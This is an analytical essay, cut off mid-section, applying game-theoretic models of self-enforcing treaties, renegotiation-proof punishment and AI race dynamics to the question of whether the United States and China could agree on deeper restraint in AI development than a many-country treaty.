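# Can the United States and China Agree on Deeper AI Restraint Than a Many-Country Treaty Could?

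## Why treaties among many countries tend to be small or shallow

No court or police force would enforce an international agreement to hold back the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Economists who study treaties without such enforcement find that those among many similar countries either attract few members or require little of them. But most of the world's leading AI comes from the United States and China, which raises the question of whether these two countries could agree on deeper restraint than a many-country treaty could achieve.

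The economists' finding came largely from work on environmental treaties in the 1990s, but the reasoning applies wherever restraint burdens the country that exercises it and benefits every country, including those that did nothing. Holding AI development to a safer pace fits this description insofar as the dangers of haste fall on everyone.

### The dilemma and its terms

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to restrain themselves or carry on. A country that restrains itself loses 1, but its restraint gives both countries a benefit of 0.6. If both restrain themselves, each gains 1.2 and loses 1, which leaves it 0.2 ahead. If only one does, it ends up 0.4 behind while the other gains 0.6. Each country is better off carrying on whatever the other does, because it gets 0.6 instead of 0.2 if the other restrains itself, and 0 instead of a loss of 0.4 if the other carries on. Both therefore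 carry on and gain nothing, although each would have gained 0.2 if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms can rely on courts to enforce a contract, but no outside authority can compel governments to keep an agreement. An agreement between governments therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep it. The economist Scott Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that treaties are voluntary in two senses. Nobody can force a government to comply with a treaty it has signed, and a government that declines to sign breaks no rule of international law.

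A treaty can fall short in breadth or in depth. Breadth is how many of the countries that matter to a problem the treaty binds. Depth is how far it makes its members go beyond what each would do alone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who introduced this notion of depth in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that governments mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A good record of compliance is therefore poor evidence of depth, and the fact that governments keep most of their treaties does not show that enforcement hardly matters, as other scholars had concluded. Downs and colleagues compared these governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

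Most agreements also run for years, so it matters how much governments care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a state puts on the next round, given its impatience and the chance that there is no next round. An interest rate of 5% per round corresponds to a δ of about 0.95. A government that saw a 50% chance of the arrangement ending before the next round would have a δ of at most 0.5, however patient it was.

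### How many countries stay in a coalition

In the usual model of treaty membership, governments first decide whether to join. The members then choose their level of restraint together to maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, a test that VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* traces to a 1983 analysis of cartels. One of the two models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) works this way, and he concluded from both that treaties improve little on uncoordinated action when many countries share the resource.

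To illustrate, suppose countries differ in size. A country of weight w gains w times the total restraint Q of all countries, and loses q²/(2w) from its own restraint q. A heavier country has more at stake and can restrain itself more for the same loss per unit. Because the loss rises with the square of q, each additional unit of restraint adds a larger loss than the one before.

A country acting alone adds restraint until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit to itself. For a country with weight w that supplies q units, that cost is q/w and the benefit is w, so q = w². Members of a coalition with total weight W count the benefit to all members, which is W per unit, so each supplies q = wW. Because their weights sum to W, together they supply W².

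Outsiders exercise the same restraint whether a member stays or leaves, so their restraint does not affect how much the member gains or loses by leaving.

- If it stays, it gains wW² and pays (wW)²/(2w), which is wW²/2. That leaves wW²/2.
- If it leaves, the remaining members supply (W − w)², and it supplies w² by itself at a cost of w³/2. That leaves w(W − w)² + w³/2.

Dividing by w shows that staying is at least as good as leaving when W²/2 ≥ (W − w)² + w²/2. If s = w/W is the member's share of the coalition's weight, this condition becomes 3s² − 4s + 1 ≤ 0, or (3s − 1)(s − 1) ≤ 0, which holds when s is between 1/3 and 1.

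A member therefore stays only if it holds at least a third of the coalition's weight. No more than three countries can each hold a third, so a stable coalition has at most three members, and it has three only if their weights are equal. With two members, the heavier can weigh up to twice as much as the lighter. An outsider likewise joins only if it would hold at least a third of the enlarged coalition's weight.

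The payoffs for ten equal countries of weight 1 show where the incentive to leave sets in.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A member of a three-country coalition gets 11.5 and would get the same as an outsider to the remaining two, so it has no reason to leave. A member of a four-country coalition gets 14 but would get 15.5 by leaving. The gain from leaving keeps growing with the size of the coalition. When all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving. The only penalty is mild, since the other nine stop counting the leaver's interests and cut their restraint by a tenth, while the leaver cuts its own by nine tenths.

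Bård Harstad's survey *On International Cooperation* (2024) derives the same limit of three for equal countries. It also notes that making restraint easier or more valuable does not raise the limit, because either change increases what a country gives up by joining and what it gains in the same proportion.

A coalition this small achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there are more countries. With N equal countries of weight 1, full cooperation would raise their combined payoff by N(N − 1)²/2 over having no agreement, while a coalition of three raises it by 6(N − 2).

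| Countries | Share of the possible gain that a coalition of three secures |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

Most of even this small gain goes to countries outside the coalition. In a world of ten countries, each of the three members gains 2, while each of the seven outsiders gains 6. The coalition is also much shallower than the problem requires. Its members restrain themselves three times as much as they would alone, but under full cooperation all ten countries would restrain themselves ten times as much.

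The exact number three is less reliable than the general pattern, because it depends on assuming that benefits rise linearly with restraint and costs rise with its square. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) gives an example with five countries in which restraint is all or nothing. Each country that exercises restraint bears a cost of 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. Two countries sign, since two is the smallest number that leaves signatories better off than if no one exercised restraint, and the other three free ride. In this version, the number of signatories rises with the cost of restraint and does not depend on how many countries there are. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* tested these two odd predictions in the laboratory.

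Larger coalitions can be stable if countries look further ahead. In the basic model, a country considering leaving assumes that everyone else will stay. Harstad describes what happens if it expects further departures and if countries that leave cannot return. A coalition of four is still unstable, but a member of a coalition of five now stays because its exit would lead others to leave until only three remained. The next stable sizes are eight, 13 and 20. In the ten-country example, a coalition of eight would secure about 76% of the possible gain instead of 12%. The result therefore depends heavily on how far ahead diplomats are assumed to look. Such foresight may partly explain why actual treaties often have many more than three members. Harstad cites the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding limits, under which 37 countries committed to cut emissions.

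### What repetition adds

Governments decide repeatedly whether to restrain themselves, so they can watch one another and respond. This allows a stronger threat than the mild one in the coalition model. The simplest version is a trigger strategy, in which every government restrains itself as long as all the others do, and after a single breach none ever restrains itself again.

In the example with equal countries, a government that cheats on full cooperation gains (N − 1)²/2 in that round, but loses the benefit of cooperation, also (N − 1)²/2, in every later round. The discounted losses total δ/(1 − δ) times the gain, so they match or outweigh it when δ ≥ 1/2. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of countries, because a larger group increases the gain from cheating and the loss when cooperation ends by the same proportion.

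Harstad obtains the same threshold, δ = 1/2, for a coalition of any size, so the number of countries does not cause the problem by itself. Below that threshold, countries can still cooperate, but less deeply. The threat can sustain at most a fraction 2δ of the extra restraint that full cooperation would require, or 60% when δ is 0.3. Harstad adds that the sustainable amount may shrink further if members sometimes miss a breach or if they resume cooperation after a while.

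Neither the threshold of 1/2 nor the limit of three is universal. Downs and colleagues worked through a case of two patient states (δ = 0.95) that would each set a tariff of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that lowers tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

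Game theory results known as folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players, however many there are, can use trigger strategies to sustain almost any outcome, including cooperation. But if this were all that mattered, Barrett observes in his 1997 paper, it would be hard to explain why countries do not always cooperate.

### Why the punishers would rather forgive

The weak point is the treaty's threat that everyone will abandon restraint for good if one country cheats. Once a country has cheated, all of them would be better off if they met, forgave the cheating and resumed restraint. Nothing prevents this, since governments renegotiate treaties all the time. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did so several times in its first decade or so. A country that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the punishment, so the treaty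 does little to deter it from cheating.

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the countries meant to punish a cheater would still want to do so when the time came. Barrett proposes a strategy called Getting Even, which game theorists had already studied for two players. A country that has cheated must restrain itself for one round while all the others do not, and then everyone returns to cooperation. The others have something to gain from this punishment because they benefit from the cheater's restraint without having to restrain themselves.

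Countries will punish a culprit only if they do at least as well by punishing it as by forgiving it at once. Suppose a country that restrains itself loses 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b, where b is below 1 so that no country would restrain itself alone. During the punishment only the culprit restrains itself, so each punisher gets b. If the punishers forgave the culprit at once, all N countries would restrain themselves and each would get Nb − 1. They will therefore punish only if b ≥ Nb − 1, or equivalently N ≤ 1 + 1/b.

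Barrett's own theorem is a little more general. In it, c is what a country gives up by restraining itself, b is what one country's restraint is worth to a country that does not restrain itself, and d is what it is worth to one that does. Full cooperation is renegotiation-proof only if N ≤ (b + c)/d. Setting c = 1 and d = b turns this into N ≤ 1 + 1/b, so the two conditions agree.

The condition always holds for two countries, because b is below 1 and 1 + 1/b is therefore above 2, but it may not hold for three. This is why Barrett, in his 2000 article, wrote of a "huge qualitative difference" between dilemmas with two players and those with three, and criticized other scholars for modelling the world's problems as if only two states were involved.

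The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. In the published version of his theory, *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Barrett (1999) reports that three countries are already "too many" for some problems, while even 200 are a "small" number for others. His numerical examples give limits of two, four and 150 countries. In the 150-country example, though, each country gains little from cooperation. A country that restrains itself loses 149 and gives 1 to every country, itself included, so if all 150 do so, each loses 149, receives 150 and gains 1 overall.

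The same pattern holds for any number of countries. Full cooperation among N countries is renegotiation-proof only if b is at most 1/(N − 1), which limits each country's net gain to 1/(N − 1) of what it spends. That limit is about half a percent among 200 countries and 50% among three, while between two countries the gain can approach 100%. Full cooperation is hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains. Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, despite the very large benefit of protecting the ozone layer. Barrett's explanation is that the benefit was so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had adopted one, so the treaty added less than its success suggests.

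Barrett tested whether respect for international law would allow larger treaties by assuming that governments always honour what they sign and choose only whether to sign. The limit on the number of members is exactly the same as before if a country's restraint is worth the same to countries that restrain themselves and to those that do not. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had never joined. Threats strong enough to keep countries from staying out are therefore also strong enough to keep members from cheating, and getting countries to join is the harder task.

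Asheim and Holtsmark (2009) raise a serious objection to the limit in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, which showed that an efficient agreement among all countries can be renegotiation-proof if δ, the weight countries give to the future, is high enough. In their treaty, only some members punish. They also use a weaker test of renegotiation-proofness, which *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* sets out. An agreement passes this test unless every member would gain by skipping the punishment and going straight back to cooperation, so a few countries that profit from the punishment are enough to block forgiveness.

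With ten countries and a b of 0.3, full cooperation gives each country 2. If nine countries had to punish the tenth, each punisher would get only 0.3, so they would rather forgive, and Barrett's condition allows no more than four countries. If only three countries punish while the other six keep restraining themselves along with the culprit, each of the three gets 2.1, slightly more than under full cooperation, so they have no reason to forgive. The culprit falls from 2 to 1.1, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.78, so all ten countries can then cooperate fully.

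But the six bystanders also fall to 1.1, though they did nothing wrong. Together they lose 5.4, while the three punishers together gain 0.3, so the bystanders could easily pay the punishers not to punish. Barrett considers such payments in an appendix to his 1997 paper and finds that his original limit returns once the countries asked to punish can compensate one another. His limit is convincing if governments can strike any bargain they like after a breach, but much less so if a treaty can leave the decision to punish with a few countries that gain from punishing and that the others cannot buy off.

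### Narrow but deep, or broad but shallow

If many countries cannot all cooperate fully, negotiators can either settle for a few members who do a great deal or include everyone and ask less of each. According to VoxEU's summary, Barrett's 1994 paper predicts that environmental treaties will take one of these two forms.

In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett asks whether countries should prefer a treaty that is "narrow but deep" or one that is "broad but shallow". He relaxes the usual notion of rationality somewhat and looks for the best treaty that every country would join. He finds that countries will often do better with the broad but shallow treaty. As he had explained two years earlier, free riding in such a treaty takes the form of every party doing too little, because holding them to more would require punishments that nobody would carry out.

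Suppose one of the ten equal countries in the coalition model breaks the treaty. To make amends, it restrains itself for one round as much as full cooperation would require, while the other nine go back to what they would do alone. Each of the nine then gains 9 compared with having no treaty. They will carry out this punishment only if the treaty is worth no more than 9 to each of them. Full cooperation fails this condition because it would be worth 40.5. Under a treaty that meets it, each country restrains itself by at most about 2.1 units, compared with 1 unit alone and 10 under full cooperation.

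The ten-country treaty is shallow, but it secures 22% of the possible gain, against 12% for a coalition of three. The first steps of restraint require less sacrifice than later ones, so ten countries that each take a first step gain more for their sacrifice than three that go further. Barrett's 2000 article gives the same reason for favouring broad treaties on climate change, where the total cost falls as more countries take part. The broad treaty would lose this advantage if further restraint did not require increasing sacrifice. It also requires more patience than a trigger strategy does. A country that breaks the treaty will accept its punishment only if δ is at least about 0.82, and this minimum rises with the number of countries.

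Harstad reaches a similar tradeoff by looking at how the members bargain. Suppose each member, when deciding its contribution, gives the others' interests only a fraction a of the weight it gives its own. Then up to 1 + 2/a countries will stay in. If they weigh one another's interests in full, a is 1 and the limit is three, as before. If a is 0.1, the limit is 21. Each of the 21 restrains itself about as much as each of the three would have, which is far less than would be best for a group of 21, but there are seven times as many of them. If enough countries are willing to join, all the members prefer the softer bargain.

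Harstad sees the history of climate diplomacy as an example of treaties being either small or shallow. The Kyoto Protocol was narrow but comparatively deep, with legally binding cuts for 37 countries, and Canada withdrew when it found its commitment costly. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each decides what to pledge, and the pledges are not legally binding. Harstad admits that two treaties are very little evidence. They fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that governments became less willing to accept binding limits.

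### What the models take for granted

These results rest on a handful of simplifications, and most of the later disputes are about whether they hold.

The first assumption is that all countries are equal. Barrett says outright that they are not, and the one-third condition indicates how much this could matter, since it depends on countries' weight, regardless of how many lighter countries there are. Two countries that far outweigh the rest can form a stable pair, although what they achieve depends on how much of the problem they account for. *Renegotiations in the Greenhouse*, which models climate negotiations, finds that with a single round of renegotiation, the only renegotiation-proof coalition consists of China and the United States. With more frequent renegotiation, larger coalitions also become possible and some do better than the pair, but a coalition of all countries remains unstable.

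The models also assume that countries are providing a single public good, one that benefits every country and from which none can be excluded. Barrett explicitly leaves out problems such as trade, where members can keep the benefits of an agreement to themselves. If countries can punish another country only by ceasing to provide the public good, they harm themselves too. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by threatening to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. AI may also fit the assumption poorly, because a country that holds back makes everyone safer but also gives up a lead over its rivals.

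Finally, the basic models leave out side payments (money, technology or market access for countries that would otherwise stay out) and assume that every member has the same obligations. Actual treaties often include such payments and set different obligations for different members. Models that treat countries as equal cannot settle whether these features can make a broad and deep agreement possible.

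## The case that two powers can reach deep restraint

In models of many-country treaties, cooperation fails because a country can leave and free ride on the remaining coalition, and because the countries that should punish a cheat would rather forgive it. Neither problem arises between two equally powerful countries. If one leaves, there is no remaining coalition to free ride on. If one cheats, the other is better off punishing it than forgiving it. So if the United States and China are the only countries whose restraint matters, they could in principle restrain themselves as much as is best for them jointly.

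### Why the threat of punishment is credible

In the two-country dilemma described earlier, each country gains 0.2 from mutual restraint. Under Barrett's Getting Even strategy, a country that cheats and then makes amends loses 0.4 for one round, while the other country gains 0.6. That is three times what the other country would gain by forgiving the cheating at once.

This mild punishment also deters cheating as effectively as the harshest one. A player that cheats gains 0.4 in that round. If cooperation then ended for good, it would lose 0.2 in every later round, which is enough to deter it when δ is at least 2/3. Under Getting Even, it loses 0.6 in the next round only, and the minimum δ is again 2/3. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, reported that, in the two-player prisoner's dilemma generally, players who can renegotiate can cooperate at exactly the same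 discount factors as players who cannot. They credited this result to the economist Eric van Damme.

They warned that cooperation is harder to sustain in most other games. In Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), two firms that compete on quantity can still share the whole monopoly profit, but only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third. In both cases, the firms can still cooperate, but renegotiation limits how unequally they can divide the profit.

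### How deep a repeated agreement can go

Restraint is usually a matter of degree. Suppose two equal countries choose levels of restraint x₁ and x₂, and country i receives b(x₁ + x₂) − xᵢ²/2. Acting alone, each chooses b, but their joint payoff is highest when each chooses 2b. An agreement could require each to choose b + y, where y is the restraint beyond what it would choose alone.

- A country that cheats drops back to b and gains y²/2 in that round.
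- Compared with having no agreement, each round of cooperation is worth by − y²/2 to each country.

The threat of permanently ending the agreement deters cheating if y²/2 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](by − y²/2), which simplifies to y ≤ 2δb. The two powers can therefore sustain any restraint up to b(1 + 2δ). This takes them a fraction 2δ of the way to full cooperation when δ is below 1/2, and they can reach full cooperation when δ is at least 1/2.

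Harstad's result for groups of any size has the same form, but in large groups it depends on a threat that the members would rather not carry out. Two countries don't need that threat, because after a breach the culprit can keep to the agreed level for one round while the other drops back to b. If the agreed level is full cooperation, the punisher gains b² in that round compared with having no agreement, twice the b²/2 it gains from a round of cooperation. One round of punishment also works at the same δ as a permanent breakdown, however deep the agreement is.

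δ depends on how quickly each country can respond to cheating and how long the rivalry is likely to last. Let δ = e^(−(r + h)τ), where r is annual impatience, h is the yearly rate at which the rivalry might end for good, and τ is the number of years a country needs to respond to the other's cheating. Full depth requires (r + h)τ to be no more than about 0.69. If r is 0.05 and the delay is one year, an h of 0.5 gives a δ of 0.58, which allows full depth. An h of 1 gives a δ of 0.35, which allows 70% of full depth.

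| Delay before an answer | Rivalry lasts 10 more years on average (h = 0.1) | 2 more years (h = 0.5) | 1 more year (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 years | 100% | 67% | 24% |
| 3 years | 100% | 38% | 9% |

Because the first steps of restraint require the least sacrifice, two powers that go 70% of the way to full restraint get 91% of the possible gain. Even if both governments expect the contest to be over within a year or two, they could achieve most of the gain from full cooperation, provided they can detect and respond to cheating within a year.

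### When one power is weaker

These calculations assume the two powers are equal. The one-third condition implies that an unequal pair is stable without side payments only if the smaller power has at least half the weight of the larger.

Suppose the larger power has a weight of 1 and the smaller has 0.4. If they maximise their joint payoff, the larger gets 0.98, up from 0.66 with no agreement, but the smaller gets 0.392, down from 0.432. More patience would not help, because the agreement leaves the smaller power worse off in every round.

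The larger power could easily pay the difference, or the two could agree that the smaller does less. At the joint optimum the smaller power restrains itself by 0.56, compared with 0.16 on its own. If the agreement asked it for only 0.4 and the larger power still supplied 1.4, the smaller would get 0.52 and the larger 0.82. Both would be better off than without an agreement, and together they would secure 89% of the possible gain. The half-weight condition is therefore a serious obstacle only if the two powers rule out payments and insist on the division of effort that maximises their joint payoff.

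### When a lead lasts

A more serious weakness of the repeated game is that every round starts afresh, so a country that cheats gains in that round but has no head start in the next. In AI, a country that cheated for a year would start the next year ahead.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a model in which leads persist. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and can change speed at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow with that firm's distance above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its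 own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

If both firms start on the threshold and develop at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they run no risk and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they risk disaster. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, and is worthwhile only if the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is lower than that. Where the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

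A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from considering a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can slow to speed g, avoid the danger until its rival catches up, and then race again. It gives up (1 − g)α in growth by slowing. If the hazard exceeds this amount, the firm gains by slowing for a while even without cooperation, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy).

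| Effective hazard | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No | Yes |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Yes | No |

Greater danger, greater patience and faster progress on safety all make restraint easier to sustain. If safety advances quickly, a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth.

Fiercer rivalry also gives firms more to gain from pacing, though they can still end up racing. If α is 2 and g is 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.9 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05, because two firms that race side by side gain almost nothing when profit depends almost entirely on being ahead. The second cutoff stays at 1, so racing remains an equilibrium over the same range.

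The pacing strategy includes a way to recover from a breach. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader holds back, and then both return to pacing. This resembles Getting Even, since the firm that jumped ahead gives up its lead. But it works only if the leader isn't too far above the threshold. Beyond a certain distance, waiting for safety to catch up is no longer worthwhile, and both firms race forever, although they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. An agreement may therefore fail because it was signed too late.

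Fudenberg and Koh also considered a grim trigger strategy, under which both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, after which both race forever. They allowed for a wider range of profit functions and assumed that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, which makes the threat of a race credible. Permanent pacing is then possible if and only if, at every capability level the firms will reach, each does at least as well by pacing as it would in a race between equals. With the original profit function, this condition is the same as the first cutoff, so endless punishment sustains permanent pacing in no more cases than the more forgiving strategy does. If the hazard is below the first cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, no threat can prevent a perpetual race.

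The players in this model are profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster harms the firms only by ending their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered wider social losses. Governments have stronger reasons than companies to consider those losses, which suggests the model may understate how much restraint two states could sustain.

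### When progress is hidden

In the model so far, each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. In another version, a firm's new capabilities stay secret for a fixed lag L, after which the firm deploys them and they begin to affect profits and risk. A firm that cheats can race unobserved for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps this lead after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

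If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the actual hazard is above the second cutoff, pacing holds at any lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the first cutoff and the actual hazard always stays below the second, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.75 above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times a firm's initial profit. On the same scale, cheating is worth (1 − e^(−2.25L))/2.25 + e^(−2.25L)/2.75, where L is the lag before the rival finds out. The first term covers that lag and the second covers the race that follows. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.36, which is less than pacing. The two are equal when L is about 0.27, so pacing requires progress to become visible within about that time. A racing firm would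 take roughly that long to raise its profit by 70% if its rival stood still.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

More patient firms can tolerate a longer lag. With a hazard of 0.75, lowering r from 3 to 1.2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.27 to about 0.86.

Hidden progress also makes the problem of forgiveness harder to solve between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's strategy there threatens an endless race once a firm discovers cheating. Neither firm would gain by slowing down alone during that race, but both might gain by agreeing to stop it. A firm that expected such an agreement would have less reason to fear being caught.

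Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries and finds that mutual restraint benefits both, but lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

### Earlier models of a race

The idea that rivals might restrain themselves out of self-interest is fairly new in models of AI races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) with first formalising a race to the bottom in AI. In that 2016 model, developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, visible progress makes disaster less likely because a firm can respond to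 what it sees.

The later paper *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to introduce a powerful and dangerous military technology. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small edge in performance brings a much better chance of victory.

A year earlier, *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, described a pact between a leader and a laggard. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Sharing keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The leader might not have that reason if it had promised money instead. When the rewards of being first are high, though, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

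*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither ever goes past the point where it would stop if it assumed its rival's technology would stay fixed. Neither fears stopping first, because each knows that its rival will follow.

This result complicates the case for two powers, because Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. If stopping is irreversible and everyone can see it immediately, having more participants need not prevent restraint. Slow detection can prevent it even with two firms, because each may expect that if it stops, the other will race for too long before noticing.

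But faster detection can make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In one of their examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would stop if it stopped itself. When detection takes slightly more than 2.3 time units on average, both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium. Between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, the only equilibrium is endless racing, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Improving monitoring between distrustful powers could therefore undermine an agreement before the monitoring became good enough to support one.

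### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel and colleagues model states directly. Two states decide whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. Four variables determine what each prefers:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead that the frontrunner has over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
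- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

A state that pauses develops safely if it wins. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, but racing against a rival that pauses improves its odds of winning as much as an extra lead of 0.15 would. Depending on the variables, the states are in one of four "strategic worlds".

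| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Either both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%, but it takes on the risk of catastrophe. The thresholds that Roussel and colleagues derive imply that racing while the other pauses stops being attractive once C reaches about 1.6, and that pausing becomes the better choice even against a rival that races once C reaches about 8.9.

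| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | It is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When one side is ahead in capability, the laggard is the obstacle to a mutual pause. In the winner-takes-all case with σ at 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner will pause whenever the laggard does, but the laggard will race unless C is at least 3.6. Above that value, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, so the gap removes the need for trust, but it also raises the value of C at which the laggard agrees to pause. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

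Roussel and colleagues describe the current situation as competitive, although the model might appear to predict that both states would already have paused, since a C of 8.9 does not seem high for an event that could include human extinction. One possible explanation is that governments believe the risk is much lower than 15%. In the model, a less risky race also brings a smaller gain in speed, which keeps the thresholds low. But if a government thought that racing carried only a 1% risk and brought the same gain in speed, a mutual pause in the evenly matched, winner-takes-all case would be stable only if C were at least 38. Whether a moratorium is in a state's interest therefore depends heavily on how much risk it thinks racing adds.

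Roussel and colleagues argue that people expect more harm from losing control of AI than they used to. They cite open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of growing concern, but weaker evidence about the US and Chinese governments, which matter most here. The polls are of Americans, and governments can sign declarations and set up institutes without slowing development.

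They assume only two players because they think superintelligence would require an "immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent." They call the assumption a legitimate simplification for now, but accept that more states might build the necessary capacity. Drawing on Armstrong and colleagues, they expect more players to make a moratorium rational in fewer circumstances.

### What both models leave out

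Neither *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* nor *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a third country that could catch up while the two leaders hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, but neither can win outright, since a lead only raises profits while the contest continues. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state does win, but both choose only once, so neither can respond to the other's cheating. The hardest case for two powers combines repeated choices with a possible outright win, because a secret advance might settle the contest before the other side could respond.

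Both models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that holding American presidential elections every four years may favour short-term decisions over long-term national interests. In the repeated game, a leader who expected to leave office soon would have a lower δ than the country as a whole.

The two sides in these models also agree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both know the safety threshold, and Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about which systems were safe, each could see itself as pacing while the other saw it as racing.

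When racing and pacing are both equilibria in the models, restraint could last once the two sides had adopted it. But the models don't cover how two governments that are already racing would switch to pacing, which would require them to agree on when to slow down, by how much, and how large a lead the stronger one could keep.

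## The case that two rivals stay shallow: bargaining, relative gains and secrecy

Having only two parties makes an agreement easier to enforce but helps much less with settling its terms. It may also make each rival warier of the other's gains and inspectors.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states almost always face two problems in turn. They have to choose one of several possible agreements, and then enforce it. Each state would prefer any of these agreements to none, but they disagree about which is best.

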